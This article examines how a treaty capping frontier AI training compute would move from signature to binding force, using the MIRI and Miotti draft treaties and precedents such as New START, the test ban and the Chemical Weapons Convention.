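# Transitional provisions in international treaties on frontier AI development

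## How a treaty comes to bind states and AI developers

Transitional provisions govern a treaty's transition period, the time from signature until every obligation applies in full. They determine which duties start early, how long legislatures have to pass the necessary laws, and what happens to existing equipment and activities. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would need such rules because companies would keep building new models while governments were still ratifying it. No such treaty exists yet, so the evidence on how its transition might work comes from treaties on trade, energy, arms control and the environment, and from draft AI treaties by researchers.

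### From signature to national law

Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text, which governments then sign. Signing expresses support and obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. For most important treaties, a state must also ratify, or formally consent to be bound, before it is obliged to carry the treaty out. A government normally needs domestic approval before ratifying. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, though presidents also conclude other kinds of international agreement with ordinary majorities in Congress or on their own authority. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify.

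A treaty binds the states that have consented to it only once it enters into force. This usually requires a set number of ratifications, so a state that has ratified may have to wait for others to do the same. Some treaties allow provisional application, in which states agree to apply all or part of the text before it enters into force.

The European Union has recently gone through most of this sequence with the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty and the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. The European Parliament later approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported. The member states' governments then had to give final approval in the Council of the EU. The EU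 ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. This was twenty months after signing, even though the EU already had a detailed AI law. The EU still has no duty to perform the convention, because too few others have ratified it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for such delays: parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries, legal compatibility reviews and the drafting of new domestic rules.

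The last stage is implementing legislation, the national law that turns a state's treaty duties into rules for companies and individuals. Because treaties are agreements between states, a frontier AI developer would not be a party to an AI treaty and could not breach it. The state with jurisdiction over the developer would owe the duty, and it would need powers to license, inspect and punish.

A treaty can bind a state before the state has the legal powers to enforce it on companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the United States from 29 April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. For about eighteen months, the country owed duties to other states but lacked the statute it needed to demand declarations from its own chemical companies. Under an AI treaty, a training run lasting only a few months could start and finish during a similar gap.

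### Two rules of treaty law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules for making, performing and ending treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. Article 46 makes one narrow exception, for a state whose consent to a treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties.

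A death penalty case shows how Article 27 works in practice. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexican nationals whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts could not enforce that judgment without legislation from Congress. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August, although the International Court had issued a further order to prevent it. In January 2009 the International Court found the United States in breach of that order. The federal government had asked Texas to comply and had no ready legal means of forcing it to, but this was no defence under international law.

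The same would hold for a treaty on AI. If a legislature failed to pass the implementing law, or a court struck it down, and a company then trained a model that the treaty prohibited, the company's home state would be in breach. But Article 27 covers only what the treaty promises. If the treaty makes a duty subject to national law, a state that follows its national law does not breach that duty. Governments that expect such obstacles at home therefore have a reason to negotiate clauses of this kind.

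China acceded to the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. Both articles still apply to the United States because they restate customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. The International Court of Justice treated Article 27 as custom in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), and US governments have long accepted much of the Convention as custom.

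### Training caps and the two draft treaties

Most detailed proposals for a frontier AI treaty regulate the size of training runs. Training a model means passing large amounts of data through specialised chips, and the work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A training cap is a treaty limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second. At half that speed, a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks, ignoring breakdowns. FLOP are an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but a cap on them is easier to check than a limit on capability itself, because chips are expensive and hard to hide in large numbers.

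Two published drafts serve as test cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the more detailed one, written for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want to postpone AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and seek to bring in nearly every other state.

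The MIRI draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training. States would also have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities and accept restrictions on research that would advance superintelligence or undermine verification. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models, starting with GPT-4 in 2023, had used more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the cap.

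The compute-cap draft is older and much shorter. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) presented a text he had prepared with Akash Wasil to halt what he saw as a race between companies to build systems they might not control. States would prohibit civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. The same article would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any FLOP count. Any state could join, and the parties would negotiate an enforcement agency afterwards, whereas the MIRI draft already provides for a technical body and inspection powers.

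Both drafts regulate developers through states. Under the MIRI draft, a state must neither carry out prohibited training nor permit it within its jurisdiction, and must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions. Under Miotti's draft, each state accepts responsibility for regulating the developers under its jurisdiction. The MIRI draft would also place American and Chinese inspectors on a company's premises. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve a monitored run, and the technical body could pause it. But only the law of the company's own country would oblige it to admit the inspectors.

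A treaty would have little existing law of this kind to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The study leaves out the United States and China, where the treaty would matter most, though it mentions California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is a hundred times the cap in either draft, and exceeding it triggers safety duties rather than a prohibition.

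### Where matters stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of frontier AI. The Council of Europe convention is a treaty, but it does not cap training. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the EU. Portfolio reports that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which do not include the EU. At that point it still needed at least four more ratifications, followed by a three-month waiting period, so it cannot have entered into force by December.

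Washington and Beijing have instead made political commitments, which are promises between governments that are not legally binding. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. They match closely on substance: the parties will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But the American version uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and a treaty would need a definition that both governments accept.

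Even the planned US-China incident channel depends on national law. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

There has been little follow-up so far. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

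Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on their content, when negotiations would take place or how the two countries would apply them. During the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

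The two states whose consent the MIRI draft depends on have no public treaty text to sign. MIRI does not expect them to move straight to a treaty. It suggests starting with domestic tracking of chips, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, followed by talks on verifiable limits. The incident channel fits among the early steps, but it is unclear whether the later ones will follow. The firmest dates come from companies. The six that signed the voluntary White House Accord in September have promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

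### How long the sequence takes

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force quickly. The presidents signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force about ten months later, on 5 February 2011. It had two parties, both with decades of practice in such agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, took more than four years from opening for signature on 13 January 1993 to entering into force on 29 April 1997. Both periods exclude the time spent negotiating the treaties.

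AI systems change considerably over such periods. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4.2 months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

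At four months per doubling, two and a half doublings would occur in the ten months between New START's signature and its entry into force. A model that could do a day's work at signature would be able to do a little over a working week's by entry into force. This calculation assumes a constant trend, but progress could speed up or slow down, and measurements are uncertain for the newest models because many of the test tasks are now too easy for them. The same calculation for the Chemical Weapons Convention gives about thirteen doublings, a factor of about 8,000, but an extrapolation that long means little.

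Even under a fixed training cap, models can become more capable, because better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10^24 FLOP limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. They allow for changing the thresholds during negotiations or once the agreement is in effect. In the compute-cap draft, the first conference to review the threshold meets a year after entry into force. Neither arrangement provides for lowering the cap between signature and entry into force, a period that would be long enough for two or three doublings on a New START timetable.

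## When the treaty enters into force, and what signature alone requires

Much of the difference between New START's ten months and the Chemical Weapons Convention's four years comes from their entry-into-force conditions, which specify which states, or how many, must ratify before the treaty binds any of them. Negotiators can set any condition they like. One that is easy to meet lets willing states start early, while a strict one makes everyone wait for the states that matter most. During the wait, signatories owe each other only a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, so a stricter condition means relying on that duty for longer.

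### Numbers, named states and weights

The simplest condition for entry into force is a minimum number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires five, three of them from member states, as LexBlog notes. A state's importance to AI does not affect the count. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, which all signed on the opening day, could meet the member-state requirement by ratifying, as could Britain, France and Germany.

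Entry into force after a set number of ratifications suits human rights treaties, in which each state mostly promises to treat people within its own jurisdiction properly, better than it suits treaties that restrain rivals. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in an annex ratify it. Each of them had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. These criteria brought in India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they also let any one of the 44 block the test ban. India objected to its inclusion and never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty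 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short.

Although more than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it binds none of them thirty years after it opened for signature. Its preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and most nuclear powers have observed voluntary moratoria on testing. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. The ratifying states may hold conferences on how to speed up entry into force, but they cannot waive the requirement that every state on the treaty's list ratify first.

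The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, set two conditions for entry into force. It needed 55 ratifications, and the industrialised countries among those 55 had to account for at least 55 percent of their group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At first, no single country could block it. But in 2001 the United States, which accounted for about 36 percent of those emissions, announced that it would not ratify. Russia, with about 17 percent, could then block the Protocol, because the remaining countries could reach only 47 percent without it. Russia ratified in November 2004, some months after the EU had agreed terms for Russian entry into the World Trade Organization, and the Protocol entered into force in February 2005.

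### What the two AI drafts provide

The compute-cap draft that Miotti presented enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. Any two states can bring it into force, even if neither has a frontier developer. For each state that joins later, it takes effect 30 days after that state ratifies.

States that ratified early would be at a disadvantage. The draft bans developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. The second state to ratify would have two months to stop its residents from using many of the leading models, while companies elsewhere kept training new ones. States would therefore have a good reason to wait for others to ratify first. Early entry into force would also start the draft's annual review conferences, where a handful of small states might review a cap that did not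 yet apply to anyone able to exceed it.

The MIRI draft's fifteen articles include no entry-into-force condition and no clause on signature or ratification, yet several of its duties depend on the date of entry into force. States have 120 days from that date to move large chip clusters into declared facilities and register them. Any further training of a model created before that date counts as post-training and falls under the draft's lower ceiling. The gap is understandable because Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and expect separate agreements to cover different parts of it, but each of those agreements would still need its own entry-into-force condition.

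If a treaty does not specify how it enters into force, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties brings it into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. This would work well enough if only the United States and China negotiated the treaty. If forty states negotiated it, any one of them could block it, and the negotiators would have unintentionally recreated the problem that has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force.

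The draft also leaves open what counts as consent. Under Articles 12 and 14, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), signature alone binds a state if the negotiators agree that it should, and ratification is necessary if they agree on that instead. Making signature binding would close the gap between signing and entry into force, but a US president could sign on those terms only for commitments he has the domestic authority to make without the Senate.

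### Whether to require both Washington and Beijing

The rest of the MIRI draft makes little sense unless both the United States and China join. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement and decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that the two countries have to start together and could bring in the others afterwards.

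If the treaty cannot enter into force until both the United States and China ratify it, each has a veto. Either government could ask for concessions on chip exports or Taiwan in return for ratifying. The second to ratify would have the stronger bargaining position, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. In the United States, as few as 34 senators could block ratification if the president submitted the agreement as a treaty.

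The two countries would keep a veto in practice even if the entry-into-force condition did not name them, because a treaty that does not bind the states where frontier developers work does not limit frontier development. Under the MIRI draft, a low threshold for entry into force could even be counterproductive, because parties must presume against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. If the agreement entered into force without the United States, the Netherlands would have to presume against letting ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, sell them to American factories. Few supplier countries would ratify on those terms.

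Making entry into force depend on ratification by a few named states has worked before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. It entered into force in March 1970, twenty months after it opened for signature, although France and China stayed out until 1992. An AI treaty could name the United States and China and also require ratification by a modest number of other states.

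The negotiators could also include a waiver to prevent deadlock. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, set very demanding conditions for entry into force but allowed each ratifying state to waive them for itself. It took effect among the states that did so in 1969, while the last state in the region, Cuba, ratified only in 2002. A similar waiver in an AI treaty would let willing states begin inspections and chip registers among themselves, provided the ban on sales to non-parties started later.

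An entry-into-force condition modelled on Kyoto's would weight states by computing capacity instead of emissions. The baseline would be hard to set. Kyoto's negotiators could use emissions figures that governments had already reported, but the MIRI draft would create its chip register only after entry into force. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even a published national total would invite dispute.

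The level of the threshold also determines which countries must join before the treaty can enter into force. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues placed about 75 percent of capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. On those shares, a 55 percent threshold would give the United States a veto and let the treaty enter into force without China. Only a threshold above 85 percent would require both. Naming the two countries in the treaty would also require both, without a dispute over how many chips each owns.

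### The duty that comes with signature

Article 18 requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, that proviso applies only to states that have consented to be bound. A state that ratified the test ban can therefore argue that the thirty-year delay has released it from the duty, but a state that only signed has to announce that it will not join.

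A state that has signed a treaty can easily announce that it does not intend to become a party. President Clinton signed the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002 the Bush administration informed the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but the letter would still have been pointless if the administration had thought that signature created no duty. American diplomats then spent years persuading other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the court.

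After entry into force, a state would have to give six months' notice to leave the compute-cap draft and twelve months' notice to leave the MIRI draft. But a signatory could end its Article 18 duty with one letter and begin a large training run the next day.

Lawyers disagree about what the duty covers. *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (2019), by Paul Gragl and Malgosia Fitzmaurice, cites a 1991 article by Joni Charme whose title calls the provision an enigma. Much depends on the word "defeat". The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention, had proposed banning acts "tending to frustrate" a treaty's object, but the diplomatic conference changed this to acts that "would defeat" it. On a narrow reading, a state breaches Article 18 only if it makes later performance impossible or pointless, for instance by promising to return a painting and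 then burning it before the treaty enters into force. On this reading, the state may still do many other things that the treaty will later forbid.

A broader reading protects the other signatories' legitimate expectations. An EU court came close to adopting this reading in *Opel Austria v Council* (1997). The Council had imposed a 4.9 percent duty on a type of Austrian gearbox less than two weeks before the agreement on the European Economic Area would have prohibited it. The court annulled the duty, even though one tariff on gearboxes would hardly have defeated the whole agreement. But the court relied on a principle of EU law that protects legitimate expectations, so a government in a dispute over an AI treaty could reasonably argue that the case doesn't apply.

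The role of motive is also disputed. In 2001, Jan Klabbers proposed a test of manifest intent, based on whether the conduct looks like bad faith. Under this test, accusers would not have to prove what officials were privately thinking. Others look only at the effect of the act.

Some acts are clear enough that these arguments do not arise. In 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test ban treaty. That treaty prohibits a single, recognisable act, whereas an AI treaty would restrict a range of activities, most of them harmless in small amounts.

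### Three acts before entry into force

Lawyers applying Article 18 would first have to identify an AI treaty's object and purpose, mainly from its preamble and central articles. Both drafts aim to prevent superintelligence. The MIRI preamble adds that the agreement's stability depends on the parties' ability to verify compliance. Miotti's preamble adds the aim of ending races between countries as well as companies.

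Article 18 forbids certain acts by states, and the duty to restrain private developers comes from a treaty that is not yet in force. When a company is involved, a government that orders, funds or licenses the conduct is therefore much more exposed to a claim of breach than one that fails to stop it.

If a signatory lets a company start a training run above the future cap of 10^24 FLOP before the treaty enters into force, that alone is probably not a breach. The state can still enforce the cap later, and treating it as binding now would give signature the effect of ratification. The MIRI draft also sets a special limit on further training of models this size, which implies that some will already exist when the treaty takes effect, so one more does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

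The scale of a training run could change the answer. If H100s perform 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 of them would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. In the ten months that New START took to enter into force, the same cluster could perform about 2,600 times that amount. If officials had good reason to think that such a run might produce the system the treaty exists to prevent, it would probably be a breach under both the narrow and the broad reading. The legal argument would then depend on a technical forecast, and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Companies would already have an incentive to train before the cut-off date, and a government that urged them to hurry would find it harder to claim good faith.

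A large, deliberate transfer of chips to a non-signatory is the most plausible breach under the MIRI draft. The agreement depends on finding existing chips and keeping them under inspection, and the exporting state may be unable to recover chips once they are in a non-signatory country. Governments are also more directly involved than in a private training run, because the sale of advanced chips often needs an export licence, and granting one is an act of the state. If a signatory approved the shipment of a 100,000-chip cluster a month before it had to declare the cluster, most observers would suspect evasion.

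The exporting government would still have a defence. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state for which the treaty is in force. Before entry into force there are no parties, so a rule against sales to non-parties cannot apply as written, because it would stop all trade in chips. The government could also argue that the sale fulfilled an old contract, or that the buyer might yet sign. These arguments would probably succeed for a few hundred chips. The case against the government is also weaker under the compute-cap draft, which requires states to report large concentrations of hardware but restricts the transfer of AI systems rather than of chips.

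A model's weights are the numerical values it acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Publishing them is irreversible for practical purposes. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of weights that are already public, although a treaty could still prevent large modifications through further training.

The case for breach is stronger under the compute-cap draft. It prohibits the possession, transfer and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP, and no state could enforce that against everyone who had downloaded a published model. A signatory could reply that many such models are already public, so one more makes little difference, but that reply gets weaker the further the new model surpasses the old ones. The MIRI draft focuses on training and allows the continued use of existing models, so releasing an ordinary frontier model would probably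 not defeat its purpose. A model able to automate much of AI research would be different, because its users could make progress towards superintelligence without any prohibited training run. But if a private company published the weights and the government had no legal power to stop it, anyone alleging a breach would still have to identify an act by the state.

Neither draft provides a body that could settle these disputes before entry into force. The MIRI draft's dispute procedure would not yet apply, and Miotti's text leaves disagreements to negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice. Negotiators could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing, at signature, on a list of acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The five nuclear powers agreed that test explosions would defeat the purpose of the test ban treaty, though only twenty years after it opened for signature. The list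 for an AI treaty might include transferring large chip clusters to states that have not signed and releasing the weights of models above a stated level of capability. Such a list would make a breach easier to recognise, but any signatory could still end its duty by announcing that it no longer intended to join.

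## Applying the treaty provisionally before it enters into force

An AI treaty's ordinary duties would not apply until ratification, even if states listed the acts that would defeat its purpose. States can take on some or all of those duties earlier by applying the treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they arrange otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

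### How provisional application begins and ends

Article 25 has only two short paragraphs. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) adds twelve guidelines and fifty sample clauses from existing treaties. A longer version, the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021), gives the Commission's reasons. The Guide mostly restates existing law, with some recommendations, and does not bind states.

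The simplest way to agree on provisional application is a clause in the treaty, which can require every signatory to apply certain articles or let each state opt in. If the treaty has no such clause, states can make a separate agreement, sometimes just an exchange of letters, or adopt a decision at a conference. A single state may also declare that it will apply the treaty, but the Commission thinks the others must expressly accept this. Provisional application can start at signature, on a fixed date or when a state gives notice. After the treaty enters into force for some states, those that have not yet ratified can continue to apply it provisionally.

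States that apply a treaty provisionally must perform in good faith the duties they have agreed to apply, and cannot use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A state that breaches these duties is responsible under international law. The other states may demand that it stop the breach and repair the damage, and may take proportionate countermeasures.

The main difference between provisional application and entry into force is that a state can leave more easily under provisional application. If a treaty in force has no withdrawal clause but still permits withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention requires twelve months' notice. The International Law Commission decided against a similar default for provisional application, partly because it found too little practice to support one. A state can therefore leave on the day its notice arrives. It may also stop applying the treaty while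 still planning to ratify it, or suspend its duties only towards a state that has seriously breached the treaty.

States can agree on different terms for ending provisional application, and the International Law Commission's sample clauses vary widely. In 2004 the United States and the Marshall Islands signed an agreement on stopping ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. It applied provisionally from signature, and either side could end provisional application at any time. Under the EU's trade agreement with South Korea, termination took effect on the first day of the month after notice. A West African energy protocol required 60 days' notice.

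A signatory has to do more under provisional application than under Article 18. Suppose a company completes a cluster of 100,000 H100s six months after its government signs an AI treaty. Under Article 18, the government could probably leave the cluster undisclosed, because silence alone would not defeat the treaty's purpose. If the states were provisionally applying a chip register, the government would be legally required to declare the cluster. If it had only made a political commitment to share the information, staying silent would damage its credibility but would not breach a legal duty.

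### Four uses in arms control

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, shows how provisional application can help when most states have ratified and a few have not. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed it on 19 November 1990. Under the accompanying *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990), they applied preparatory provisions for twelve months from signature, a period they could extend. These included provisions for a Joint Consultative Group, which worked out its own procedures and how states would share the cost of inspections. If any state announced that it would not join the treaty, provisional application would end for all states.

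The same states used political commitments for matters they did not want in the treaty. In a separate declaration, they promised that none of them would keep more than 400 combat naval aircraft permanently based on land in the treaty area.

After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty needed ratification by 29 states. *The Last Crisis*, a history of this period, recounts that Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan could not finish ratifying it in time for a summit in Helsinki in July 1992. The other 26 held more than 90 percent of the weapons that the treaty limited. Lynn Hansen, an American ambassador, proposed applying the whole treaty provisionally. US treaty lawyers rejected the idea, but the president and key senators approved it, and the negotiators persuaded the other governments in about ten days.

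The resulting agreement, *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), applied every provision of the treaty from 17 July for up to 120 days. Deadlines tied to entry into force also ran from 17 July, so the remaining ratifications would not delay them. The last two states ratified in October, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November, five days before the provisional period was due to end. The United States had ratified the previous winter, so provisional application spared it a wait for other countries without bypassing the Senate.

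New START is a better guide to what a president can do before the Senate votes. The Senate consented by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, more than eight months after signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). The US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* lists what the United States and Russia applied in the meantime. From signature on 8 April, they used the treaty's definitions, could meet in its consultative commission and had to give each other nine kinds of notification, including notice of missile launches. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of remote monitoring. Within 45 days of signature, they had to exchange diagrams of the sites that inspectors would later visit.

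New START's limits on warheads and launchers, its inspections and its regular data exchanges did not apply provisionally. The previous START treaty had expired in December 2009, and New START inspections could begin only 60 days after entry into force. Provisional application gave the United States and Russia useful information and a place to raise concerns, but they went about sixteen months without a treaty right to inspect each other's nuclear bases.

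Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for a month. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 and American threats of military action, the Syrian government agreed to join. It deposited its accession on 14 September, and the Convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October, as the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force* (2013) reported. Syria declared that it would apply the Convention in the meantime, and inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before Syria was formally bound.

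The legal basis for Syria's provisional application of the Chemical Weapons Convention was uncertain. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators had not discussed the idea. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, treated Syria's declaration as a request, and its director-general forwarded it to the member states (OPCW, 2013). According to the International Law Commission, none objected, although the Commission's own test requires express acceptance. On 27 September 2013, the UN Security Council separately ordered Syria to cooperate, so the inspectors did not have to rely on the declaration alone.

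Syria let in inspectors quickly because it faced the threat of force, and its cooperation did not last. International investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several chemical attacks after 2013. The case therefore offers little evidence that a government under less pressure would move as fast, or that quick early steps predict later compliance.

Iran's case shows how a state can end provisional application. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and wider access than its ordinary inspection agreements. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 16 January 2016, while other countries lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to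 stop applying the protocol unless Iran obtained sanctions relief. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol on 23 February.

Inspectors had benefited from the protocol for five years, but Iran stopped applying it with eight days' notice. Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran had ratified, would have required three months' notice. Iran's basic inspection agreement remained in force. Ratifying the protocol might not have kept it in operation once the wider deal collapsed, but a formal withdrawal would have been slower and politically harder.

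### Who can commit a state before its legislature acts

New START's early duties were easy for a president to accept because they mostly concerned forces under his command. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton wrote in her letter submitting the treaty that it would not require implementing legislation (reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, 2010). A treaty on frontier AI would require it, because companies own most of the chips and do most of the training.

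An American president can apply a treaty provisionally before the Senate votes if the president has the authority to make the same commitment through an executive agreement. That authority can come from the Constitution, an existing statute or an earlier treaty. The president also needs the legal power to carry out the treaty's duties. The executive branch must report executive agreements to Congress, but Congress does not have to approve each one.

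The Clinton administration tested this power with a 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining. It began applying the agreement provisionally that November without a Senate vote and obtained a provisional seat at the International Seabed Authority. The agreement allowed such arrangements only until November 1998. The Senate had not approved the agreement by then, and the United States lost its seat.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also bars the executive from using statutory powers to commit the United States to limiting its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Such a commitment must go through the Senate as a treaty, or Congress must authorise it by law. Congress authorised one by law in 1972, when it approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze numbers of missile launchers.

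A chip register or an incident channel would probably fall outside this restriction because neither limits weapons, but a training cap on military models could well fall within it. A cap on civilian models is harder to classify, especially if the armed forces depend on those models. The Act refers to action under statutes, so a president might argue that it does not affect powers that come directly from the Constitution. A court might never settle that argument, but senators could use the Act to oppose provisional application.

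Under China's 1990 treaty procedure law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties, including those that conflict with Chinese law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, can approve many others. The law does not mention provisional application, so the government would have a stronger legal basis for starting duties it can perform under existing law than for starting duties that require new legislation. The Standing Committee normally meets every two months, so it could also approve early application fairly quickly if the leadership wanted it to.

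In the EU, Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly allows the Council to authorise provisional application when it authorises signature. The European Parliament must consent before the EU concludes most important agreements, but Article 218(5) does not give it a vote on applying them provisionally. For major trade agreements, the Council often waits for Parliament's vote anyway.

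The EU and Britain finished their post-Brexit trade agreement in late December 2020. Applying it provisionally from 1 January 2021 avoided a gap in their trading rules. They later extended the provisional period to the end of April, and the European Parliament consented only a few days before that deadline. The EU can provisionally apply only the parts of an agreement that fall within its own powers. National security remains the responsibility of its member states, so provisions on military AI would probably need separate national decisions.

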